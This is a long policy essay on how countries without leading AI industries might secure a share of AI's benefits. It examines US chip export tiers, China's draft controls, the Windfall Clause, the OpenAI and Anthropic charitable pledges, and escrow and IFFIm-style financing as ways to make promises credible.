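Countries that want to run AI on their own soil have to buy chips, and most of the best chips are American designs that need US permission to be exported to many countries. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers.

- The top tier had 18 close allies, including Canada, Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips with few restrictions.
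- Most other countries were in the middle tier. Each could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips in total through 2027, with ways to get more if companies or governments accepted security conditions.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, said the rule would let "trusted partners" use advanced AI for the benefit of civil society, but the rule placed many countries below the most trusted tier. Although the EU is a single market, the rule put ten of its members in the top tier and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. Switzerland and Israel were also in the middle tier.

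In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, and the caps never kept chips from any country. The administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The middle-tier countries welcomed the withdrawal, and it supports the optimists' view, since Nvidia and other American companies had campaigned against the rule. But it also made planning harder for those countries, because a government facing a cap of 50,000 chips knows what it can probably get. Without the rule, governments that still needed licences under older controls had to negotiate case by case. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did well in these negotiations. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest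 chips to a leading AI company in each country. Both countries had promised large investments in the United States and had direct access to the president, advantages that a government with less money could not easily match.

Within four months, the United States had published and withdrawn a list of countries it trusted. Neither administration had broken a promise, but a country deciding in January 2025 whether to build a large data centre could not have known which terms would apply once it was built.

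### China's draft controls

A country worried about American restrictions can turn to China, whose companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, software agents and computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

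The draft restricts almost the opposite of what the American order did. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

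Under these rules, a Kenyan clinic could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a Kenyan ministry might have to wait for a licence before installing a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre. Kenya would therefore find it easier to get the kind of access that China can later cut off.

That may not be the purpose of the draft, since nobody can recall a copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous. But other countries can no longer assume that China will release its next generation of models as freely as the last. Two suppliers are still better than one, since neither can threaten a cut-off without helping the other. This protection lasts as long as both have something comparable to sell and don't restrict it at the same time.

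### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also deny access to a model by never releasing it. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

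The employees are worried about safety, and a non-leading state has no interest in receiving a model that nobody can control. But the state would still be at a disadvantage, because a company with a strong internal model can use it to write software, design drugs or improve its next model. Other countries would have to buy the results without being able to produce them themselves.

An ordinary promise of access would not prevent this. Suppose the United States had guaranteed Kenya every model that an American company sells to the public, on the same day and at the same price. The companies could fully honour this guarantee and still keep for themselves a model two years ahead of the public ones. Kenya could complain if it received a public model late, but it could not know how far the public models had fallen behind the private ones.

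A recipient could instead ask for a promise about the gap, for example that the companies will report their internal models' abilities to an international body, or share medical discoveries made with those models. Such terms would be hard to verify from outside, and the leading state would probably regard the most important internal models as military secrets.

### What other countries believe

Surveys show limited public trust in both leading states. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In another Pew survey from spring 2025, more than half of Canadians named the United States as their country's most important ally, and more than half named it as the greatest threat.

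These figures are suggestive at best. The AI survey did not ask whether either country would share benefits or keep its word, and someone who thinks the United States regulates AI too loosely could still expect American companies to keep selling it. Pew finished both surveys more than a year before the June order. A finance ministry with a team of lawyers may also judge an offer quite differently from the public.

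Officials' statements are more direct evidence, but officials have other reasons for making them. In early June, before the order, the European Commission had presented a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and Virkkunen used the episode to call for the plan's quick adoption. Macron has promoted French AI companies for years. Governments' private requests may be more revealing. The G7 members wanted the United States to name them as trusted partners, which suggests that they thought an American assurance had some value.

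Government spending on national AI is weaker evidence of distrust than many people think. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in April 2024, when its relations with the United States were much better. Governments also want jobs, models that work well in their own languages, and a place to process military or medical data. Much of the money is spent on American chips, which makes the buyer newly dependent on American export licences.

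Even purely precautionary spending is weak evidence of how much a government distrusts its supplier. Suppose losing access for a year would cost a country 100, and a backup that prevents the loss costs 3 a year. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 3% a year. A government that is 95% sure its supplier won't cut off access that year would buy it, and so would one that is only 50% sure. A poor country might expect a cut-off and still buy nothing because it cannot afford the 3.

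Stronger evidence that a government doubts the leader's promises would be if it kept paying for a worse model when a better foreign one was available at a lower price, or turned down an offer that would clearly have benefited it provided the leader kept its word. A buyer that insists on a year's notice before any cut-off, and accepts a higher price in return, also shows roughly how much that risk worries it.

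## Company promises to share very large profits

A country that worries about losing access to American models might prefer a share of the money made from them, which it could spend on a Chinese model, a data centre or anything else. A government that promises such money usually has to budget for it again each year. A company can instead sign a contract that still binds it after its managers and investors have changed.

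The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company pledges to give away part of any very large profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues argue that companies should sign it early, while nobody knows which of them, if any, will earn that much. No leading AI company has signed it.

### What a company would owe

The rates work like income tax bands, with the bands set as shares of world output. The company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration.

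World output was about $117 trillion in 2025. A company with a profit of 2% of that would have earned $2.34 trillion before tax.

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $117 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $1,053 billion | 1% | $10.5 billion |
| From 1% to 2% | $1,170 billion | 20% | $234 billion |
| Total | $2,340 billion | | $244.5 billion |

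The payment is 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of the company's profit. It is well above the $174 billion in aid that the main donors together gave in 2025.

The clause would raise large sums only if a single company became enormously profitable. A company with profits equal to 5% of world output would owe about $947 billion, almost all of it from the 20% band. If ten companies each had profits equal to 0.5% of world output, their combined profit would be the same, but they would owe only $47 billion in total. A country that wanted a share of AI's profits however they were divided among companies would need lower thresholds or a clause that added the companies' profits together.

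When O'Keefe and colleagues checked company accounts for 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had passed the lowest threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output. Several technology companies have passed the threshold since. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, and Nvidia made about $120 billion in its financial year to January 2026. Their profits before tax, which the clause would count, were higher. OpenAI was still losing money in 2025.

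A company with $150 billion of pre-tax profit would owe 1% of the $33 billion above the threshold, or $330 million. This low band is meant to give companies practice at paying before the sums become painful. But paying $330 million without complaint would not show that a company would pay $244 billion.

### Why sign, and would the company try to escape?

A promise of this kind is cheap while a windfall is unlikely. A 1% chance of owing $244 billion in thirty years, discounted at 10% a year, costs about $140 million today. In return, the company may get immediate goodwill from employees, customers and governments. The expected cost rises as a windfall gets closer, so O'Keefe and colleagues think there is limited time to get companies to sign. They also note that a company's willingness to sign, if anything, suggests that it does not expect a windfall soon.

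The AI researcher Jan Leike objected in 2020 that a company facing such a debt would have an enormous incentive to find a loophole. If it made $11 trillion in a year, he argued, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for that year alone. The people who drafted the clause might have had $10 million, a millionth as much, and would have had to guess the company's tactics years in advance. He could think of no legal case with such a large gap in resources. McDonald's largely won the "McLibel" case after spending several million dollars suing two activists who had about £30,000 for their defence, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

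Leike said his figures were invented. At the illustrative rates, a company with a profit of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion. It would therefore have less reason to fight paying than he supposed, though still far more than any company has had before.

One reply is that extra legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and searched every document, another billion dollars may do little to persuade a judge that it doesn't owe a debt it plainly owes. O'Keefe's own answer was to improve the contract. The company could agree to pay the legal costs of whoever enforces the clause, and to accept the conditions that lenders impose on borrowers, such as rules on how it keeps its accounts and where it is based. The recipient could also hold its claim as a security that it can sell. If a charitable fund sold a tenth of its claim to banks and pension funds,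 the company would have to fight them in court as well.

These changes would make the legal fight less one-sided, and selling part of the claim would also bring in some money before any windfall. But if the company can keep the case in court for ten years, a fund with hungry people to feed may still settle for $50 billion now instead of the $244 billion it is owed.

Some simple forms of evasion are easy to prevent. The clause could count the profits of the whole group, so that the company could not avoid it by moving profits to a subsidiary. The company also could not legally empty its accounts by paying shareholders first, because American companies must set aside what they owe before paying dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues also think selling the valuable AI system to a company that has not signed would be pointless, since the sale price would count as profit.

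A company could still avoid paying by selling early enough. Suppose a company with little other profit has an AI unit that insiders expect to earn a windfall, while everyone else values it at $100 billion. The company sells the unit for shares in the buyer and passes those shares on to its own shareholders. The $100 billion is below the lowest threshold, so nothing is due, and the shareholders still own part of the future windfall. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that the clause probably can't by itself solve the problem of a company that deliberately breaks its commitments.

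### Would investors avoid a company that signed?

Investors may prefer a company that hasn't promised to share very large profits. Companies that made this promise would then raise less money and be less likely to earn such profits, which would go instead to a company with no obligation to share them.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the company pay in shares instead of cash, and letting it sell new shares whose owners have first claim on windfall profits. Paying in shares does not help much by itself, because handing over $1 billion of new shares makes the company's existing owners about $1 billion poorer, just as paying in cash would.

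Protecting new investors would help, but it would open another loophole. Suppose a company has 80 shares when it signs and later issues 10 that the clause doesn't cover. The top rate of 50% then applies to only 80 of its 90 shares, so the effective rate falls to 44%. A young company may issue new shares to investors and staff many times, until the clause covers almost none of its shares. O'Keefe later favoured creating a special class of shares at signing, worth very little at first and held by a trust. Later investors would know about these shares and could account for them in the price they paid.

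This would not remove the disadvantage, because new investors would still pay a little less. The disadvantage would be small while a windfall looked remote, and it would disappear if every serious competitor had signed.

### What a court could do

If a company earns a windfall and doesn't pay, the recipient has a fairly straightforward case. A court can calculate the debt from the formula in the contract and the profit shown in the company's accounts.

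Compensation is much harder to get if the company breaks the contract before the windfall, for example by secretly selling its best AI system. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis by a law student, concludes that English courts would offer no adequate remedy for many such breaches.

English courts try to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When that depends on something that might have happened, the court estimates the chance and awards damages in proportion, or nothing if the chance is too speculative. Suppose insiders know that the system they sold had a 50% chance of producing a payment of $244 billion. A judge who agreed would award about $122 billion, but a judge who put the chance at 1% would award about $2.4 billion, and one who found it too speculative would award nothing. If the company expects a sceptical judge, it may be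 cheaper to break the contract than to keep it.

A company may also argue that the loss is too remote, meaning that the two sides could not have expected it when they signed. I think this defense is weaker than the problem of proof, because it is hard to claim that nobody expected a windfall when the contract is about windfalls. The recipient would still have to show what the system could have become, and the company holds most of the evidence.

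The recipient might prefer a court order making the company keep its promise. English courts rarely make such orders when money would be adequate compensation, and a promise to pay money seems an obvious example. They also won't order a company to fulfill a promise of a pure gift, or to break a deal with a buyer who acted honestly. They are more likely to enforce a promise of special shares that nobody can buy elsewhere, which is another argument for paying in shares.

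Careful drafting can reduce these problems. The recipient can give something in return, such as running the aid programmes, so that the promise is not a pure gift. The two sides can have a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall, though the company would probably want sceptics on it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also recommends that the company give notice before transferring rights in its AI systems, so the recipient has time to ask a court to stop the transfer. The contract could also use another country's law.

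O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about American law. They argue that a court could enforce the clause even if it counted as a gift, because American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charity. They also expect courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, to reject a shareholder's attempt to stop the payments, because this would harm an innocent recipient. A shareholder would normally have only about three years from the signing to sue. This reasoning is plausible, but no court has dealt with a pledge close to this size.

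A foreign government probably could not sue to enforce the basic version of the clause. The company's contract is with the fund that distributes the money, so the fund has the right to enforce it. Kenya, for example, can sue in an American court, but to enforce this contract it would generally have to show that the company and the fund meant to give it rights, not just that Kenyans might benefit. A Kenyan citizen would have the same difficulty.

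Outsiders would also find it hard to challenge the fund if it received the money but spent it badly. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having the charity give a named outsider the right to sue, or putting the money in a trust for everyone alive, whose beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account. A non-leading state should ask for the contract to name it, or a body it helps to control, as a party with the right to enforce payment.

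### When would rivals sign together?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models mathematically when competing companies would choose to sign such a clause. In the model, each company decides how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The fastest company wins the whole prize, but if it was careless, a disaster may destroy the prize for everyone. The clause takes effect only if every company signs.

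In the model, a company's result is worth 0 after a disaster and 1 if it wins safely. In one example, two companies compete, and each values a safe win by its rival at 0.5. Without a clause, the model gives a 23% risk of disaster and an average result worth 0.58 for each company.

If both companies promise to give away the entire prize, winning is no more profitable than losing, so neither has a reason to be careless and the risk of disaster falls to zero. They will sign if a safe world in which the winner donates everything is worth at least 0.58 to them. That threshold is slightly higher than the value of losing to the rival, so a company that cared only about its own profits might refuse.

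The clause becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the risk of disaster without a clause rises to 45%, and each company's expected payoff is only 0.33. A company would then do better to sign even if it disliked the donations more than a rival's victory.

Bova and colleagues also call the clause credible, because companies rarely want to leave it once they learn who is ahead. This is reassuring about companies in a close race, but a leader that is far enough ahead can take full care and still win, so the clause gives it nothing in return for the profits it would share. By my calculation from their assumptions, this happens in 56% of races in the two-company example. Such a leader would rather have no clause, yet its promise matters most to other countries.

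The model also ends before the winner has to pay, so it shows why companies might sign, and why some would stay in during the race, but doesn't cover the possibility that the winner keeps the money. Bova and colleagues leave cross-border clauses, and clauses involving competitors other than companies, to later research. In practice, getting every company to sign would mean getting Chinese companies to sign too.

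Persuading companies to sign together also carries a legal risk. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if companies publicised their clauses and urged rivals to join, British regulators might treat this as an unlawful agreement to limit competition, which would make the contracts void. It considers this unlikely, but advises companies not to promote the clause loudly. However, with less publicity, companies would face less embarrassment if they broke the promise.

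### OpenAI removes its cap

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. In 2019 the company, founded as a nonprofit, set up a business that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares, which have no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26%, plus rights to more shares if the company's value rises enough.

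The new arrangement is not necessarily worse for charity. Suppose the old caps had let investors take $1 trillion in total.

| Value of OpenAI | Charity's part with the cap | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the foundation's stake is worth more to charity than the old promise unless OpenAI's value rises above about $1.35 trillion. The foundation also already has the shares, whereas the old promise would have paid out only after investors had received everything they were owed. The extra share rights would reduce the shortfall at very high valuations, but in an extreme windfall charity would probably still get much less than under the old promise.

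OpenAI changed a promise about very large profits before those profits arrived, because it wanted to raise a great deal of money and investors disliked the cap on their returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let the change go ahead. Other countries had no part in the decision, although OpenAI had been saying since 2018 that it would benefit all of humanity.

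At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the richest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of those assets. In early December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million of it.

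A new foundation needs time to hire staff and choose projects, and it can't quickly turn shares in a private company into cash. Even so, if it paid out 5% of these assets a year, it would give more than $8 billion annually. The shares guarantee that the charity will benefit if OpenAI does well, but they don't determine how soon it will pass that benefit on to others.

### Anthropic's two kinds of pledge

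Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company planned to dedicate 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and that its seven founders said they would give away 80% of their own shares.

The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. They may well keep their word, and they would face considerable criticism if they didn't. But if a founder changed their mind, a country that had counted on the money could do nothing about it.

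The fund is a firmer promise. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into it, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. If Anthropic cannot take those shares back, it will not have to decide again whether to give them up should they become worth ten times as much.

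Both promises are in shares, so their value depends on Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private price to estimate that the founders held about $99 billion of stock in October, before the offering, which made the pledge worth $79 billion. A month later the pledge was worth $33 billion more, but a bad year for AI companies could reverse that gain. Promises like these suit a country that wants a share of a windfall better than one that needs steady income to pay nurses every month.

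Many Anthropic employees may also donate, and the company will match some of their gifts at up to three to one. Most of those employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If the donors followed through and all the money went abroad, that would equal about a fifth of all aid in 2025.

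### How much is owed to people abroad?

None of these promises gives people outside the United States a legal right to any particular sum. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but it could pursue that mission by paying for medical research in Boston. Such research might help patients everywhere, or mainly those who can afford the resulting drugs. Anthropic's founders could spend their money on global health, animal welfare or making AI safer.

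The Windfall Clause leaves the question open too. O'Keefe and colleagues see it as a main advantage of the clause that it can pay people in other countries, while taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. They sketch three ways to distribute the money: a fund that looks for the projects that do the most good, a trust for everyone alive, and a fund that uses AI for development goals. Only the trust would give people in every country an equal claim. If it divided the $244.5 billion equally, each person would get about $30, and around $234 billion would go to people outside the United States.

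A clause could reserve a fixed share for other countries, but a company would find that harder to defend at home, particularly if its products had put Americans out of work. Governments that want such a share would have to ask for it before the company signs, because otherwise the company and its chosen fund would set the terms.

### What the company's own government can still do

The company's government isn't a party to the contract and can still tax the profits it covers. Suppose the United States imposed a 90% tax on the company that earned $2.34 trillion. The company would have $234 billion left, less than the $244.5 billion it owed under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax should replace the payment, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. They would accept a well-designed global tax, but not a badly designed national one. That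 distinction would protect other countries on paper, but the company would have little left to pay them if it had already paid the American tax.

The government can also restrict where the money goes. The United States regularly uses sanctions to stop payments to particular countries, and Anthropic had to comply quickly when the order of June 2026 restricted its models. A fund based in several countries, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would be harder for the government to control, but only once the money has left the United States.

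In an emergency, the government could take over the company or cancel its obligations by law. The United States has cancelled private promises on a large scale before. Many American bonds once promised repayment in gold or its value, to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. In 1933 Congress declared those promises unenforceable, and the next year the government raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. A lender owed the value of an ounce of gold then received $20.67 in paper money instead of $35. Lenders sued, but in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the law for private bonds, even though the contracts were clear and many borrowers could have paid what they had promised.

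## Making a broken promise costly

The lenders who lost their gold clauses in 1933 had clear contracts, but the American government lost very little by cancelling the clauses. Besides a clear contract, a non-leading state can ask the leader to put up something valuable that it would lose if it stopped sharing the benefits.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorts the costs that can make a government's word believable by whether the government bears them now or later and whether they depend on what it does afterwards.

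| | Same cost whatever the leader does later | Cost depends on what the leader does later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays now | Sunk cost: building a data centre in Nairobi as a gift | Reducible cost: a deposit that the leader recovers by keeping its promise |
| Leader pays later | Instalment cost: running that data centre for ten years | Tied hands: a penalty for defaulting |

One project can involve several of these costs. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek notes that some instalment costs create their own commitment problem, because the government may stop paying them. A promise to run the Nairobi data centre for ten years has the same problem.

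In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost improved credibility when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, but his theory is mainly about threats to fight, where paying some of the costs of war early makes the war cheaper to start. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to promises, where a government would recover its money by keeping its word.

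### Why gifts in advance prove little

Suppose the leader in the earlier example now earns 1,000 a year and has promised other countries 50 of it. In return they will close their AI programmes, which is worth 60 a year to the leader. A sincere leader gains 10 from the deal, while one that plans to default keeps the 50, suffers the penalty of 8 and gains 52.

A sincere or an insincere leader might first offer the other countries a gift to win their trust. The sincere leader would spend at most the equivalent of 10 a year on it, while the insincere one would spend up to 52. The insincere leader would therefore match any gift the sincere one was willing to give, so the other countries could keep the gift but couldn't tell from it whether the leader was sincere.

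Patell and Guest prove a similar result for promises not to attack. In their model, a rival will start a war unless a rising state reassures it. A restrained state would pay up to the cost of that war to avoid it. An aggressive state would pay that much plus everything it expects to gain from dominating the rival later. The aggressive state would therefore pay any sum the restrained state would, so paying does not show that a state is restrained, even if the payment is spread over future instalments.

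A sincere leader could outspend an insincere one if it valued sharing for its own sake at more than 42 a year, the amount an insincere leader gains by defaulting. Few governments are likely to care that much about payments to foreigners.

Penalties, by contrast, can work without revealing who is sincere. If the penalty for defaulting exceeds 50, both kinds of leader will pay. A penalty large enough to deter the least willing successor can also restrain the next government, which helps considerably with the type shift problem. But the power shift problem remains, because the debt grows with the leader's income and the penalty must grow with it.

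### Escrow, step by step

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable until the two sides meet agreed conditions. The United States and Iran used one in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. After Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the money went partly to Iran and partly to repay its foreign loans.

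Iran also put $1 billion into an account in the Netherlands to pay Americans who won claims against it before a new tribunal in The Hague. It had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran did so for about a decade and then stopped, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation. By then American claimants had received more than $2 billion. The deposit had worked well, but refilling it still depended on Iran keeping a promise.

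An escrow for AI money would have to settle five things.

1. **What the leader deposits.** It could be cash, shares or computer chips. Patell and Guest find chips promising because the United States could keep a large number in another country and still use them over the internet.
2. **Who holds the deposit.** The holder has to be out of the leader's reach, and willing to stay in the role under pressure.
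3. **What counts as default.** "$50 billion by 30 June" is easy to check. "A fair share of AI's benefits" would lead to years of argument.
4. **Who decides.** The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent, made the penalty close to automatic. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the council could not save it with a veto. An AI escrow could similarly release the deposit unless a panel confirmed that the leader had paid.
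5. **Who receives the deposit after a default.** If it goes to the countries that missed a payment, it compensates them as well as punishing the leader. But it also gives them a reason to allege defaults that have not happened.

The parties also need to decide when the leader gets its deposit back. Patell and Guest warn that if the return date is fixed, the leader could wait for it and then break its promise. Avoiding this problem is another advantage of chips that the leader can use without ever taking them home.

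The Iran deal also shows that when only one side has something at stake, the other can withdraw. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, which his predecessor had made and which carried no automatic penalty for the United States.

### How large a deposit?

At an income of 1,000, the leader gains 42 a year by defaulting, so a deposit of just over 42 would stop it from skipping a single payment. To stop it from abandoning the payments for good, the deposit has to be worth more than 42 a year forever, which is 840 at 5% interest.

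| Leader's AI income | Owed each year | Yearly gain from default | Deposit to deter one missed payment | Deposit to deter permanent default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| 500 | 25 | 17 | 17 | 340 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 840 |

Other countries would want the deposit early, while they still have something to bargain with. But a leader earning 100 a year can hardly deposit 840. If it deposited 84 in cash and kept the interest, the deposit would stop deterring permanent default once the leader's income passed 244.

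A deposit of shares in the leader's AI companies would keep up better as the leader's income grew. If investors valued those companies at 20 times the income in the example, a deposit of 5% of the shares would be worth 100 at first and 1,000 once the leader's income had risen tenfold. If the leader then defaulted, it would save the 50 it owed but lose 8 and the deposited shares, which had been earning it 50 a year.

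The leading state would first have to obtain the shares, perhaps by buying them or by letting companies pay some of their taxes in shares. The profits might also move to newer companies whose shares were not deposited. A more serious problem is that American law governs shares in American companies, wherever the owner lives. A government willing to default might also cancel those shares or tax away their value.

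Chips in a foreign data centre would be harder to cancel, but they lose value as better ones appear, so the leader would have to keep adding new ones. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They also warn that a very powerful United States might take its deposit back by force, although the holder could destroy it first. Force seems unlikely in a dispute over money, but the United States might put trade pressure on the holder.

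### Who controls the deposit?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They could do this because Russia had left the money in their financial systems, but they could not freeze the gold it kept at home or its reserves in China.

The EU held about €210 billion of the frozen Russian assets (Liboreiro, 2025, *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets*). Most of that was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels that *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026) calls "an unlikely geopolitical actor". In late 2025, American and Russian envoys drafted a peace plan under which the EU would release the money for use by Ukraine, Russia and the United States. In December the EU made the freeze indefinite, so nobody could use the assets in a settlement without European approval (Fortune,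 2025). Europe had been left out of drafting the plan, but it could block this part because it controlled the money.

The EU found it much harder to agree on spending the money. A week later, its leaders failed to agree on using the Russian assets to back a loan to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared Russian retaliation (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU leaders agree on €90bn loan for Ukraine* (2025)). Russia's central bank had announced a lawsuit against Euroclear, and Belgium wanted other EU countries to share the risk. The rating agency Fitch put Euroclear on watch for a possible downgrade while leaders discussed the plan, and lifted the warning after they dropped the plan (the International Bar Association's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine*). The EU instead borrowed the €90 billion for the loan, and kept the right to use the assets for repayment later.

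The holder of an AI deposit might be willing to keep it from the leading state but afraid to give it to anyone else. The agreement should therefore require the holder to pay out after a ruling, and recipients should share the cost of any lawsuits. Dividing the deposit among several countries would also make it harder for the leading state to pressure them all.

Today the United States holds other countries' deposits more often than it makes its own, because many countries keep dollar reserves there. In 2021 it froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's reserves. A deposit in New York would not protect other countries from the American government. After 2022, no leading state is likely to deposit a large sum abroad without carefully considering who might keep it.

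### Pledges that investors have lent against

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity founded in 2006, borrows against donors' pledges, which makes the pledges harder to abandon. Governments sign legally binding agreements to pay IFFIm for up to 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds, passes the proceeds to the vaccine alliance Gavi, and uses the governments' payments to repay investors.

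Eleven governments have pledged about $9.7 billion to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) and will finish paying in 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). They had paid $6 billion by the end of 2025. Gavi had already received $6.6 billion by then, according to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. If a donor defaults now, investors could lose money that Gavi has already spent on vaccines.

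The donors' payment record is good. IFFIm calls the occasional delays administrative and immaterial, and Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026) adds that donors usually resolved them within days, although one country paid several months late in 2019. Britain, which accounts for 46% of the outstanding pledges, has cut its total aid sharply since 2021, yet Fitch still describes donors' payments as consistent and timely. By contrast, the United States has never been an IFFIm donor, and it gave Gavi nothing in 2025 (GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker*). Governments that accept binding pledges may be more reliable in the first place, so the bonds may not fully explain the good record.

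A donor that refused to pay IFFIm would seriously breach an enforceable agreement and might also alarm its own lenders. If Britain saved £1 billion by defaulting, but lenders then charged it 0.05 percentage points more on £300 billion of new borrowing, it would pay an extra £150 million a year in interest. That would use up the saving in about seven years. Lenders might not react so strongly, since Fitch notes that a missed payment to IFFIm would not count as a default on a donor's ordinary debt.

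Donors could still pay less than they pledged. Spain's Council of Ministers has to approve Spain's payment every year. Donors can also pay less if certain poor countries fall far behind on debts to the IMF. If Ethiopia did, for example, payments would fall by 5%. IFFIm protects investors by limiting its borrowing, currently to 76% of the pledges' full value. Under IFFIm's *Base Prospectus* (2025), investors can claim only IFFIm's own assets, so they would depend on IFFIm to pursue a donor that defaulted.

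A similar facility could work for fixed AI payments. If the leader pledged 5 a year for 20 years, the pledge would be worth about 62 today at 5% interest. Under IFFIm's current limit, the facility could raise about 47 immediately, while the leader was still earning only 100 a year. The price of the bonds would also show how much investors trusted the leader.

This helps a great deal with the type shift problem, because a new government would have to break a contract with IFFIm and harm its investors, rather than leave aid out of the next budget. It also eases the power shift problem, since recipients get much of the money before the leader becomes very powerful. But recipients would not share in the leader's later growth, and investors would be reluctant to lend much against 5% of an unpredictable income.

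### Orders placed in advance

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if a company supplies it. In 2009, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had been reluctant to build enough capacity, partly because buyers could force the price down once the factories existed. The scheme paid them $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply and no more than $3.50 after that. The World Bank agreed to pay on time even if a donor did not. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, although some would probably have received them anyway.

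COVAX also had a fund called an advance market commitment, but this money did not give it priority for doses. IFFIm provided about $975 million for COVAX, of which $480 million was still unspent when the programme closed. Donors agreed to move the unspent money to other vaccine work.

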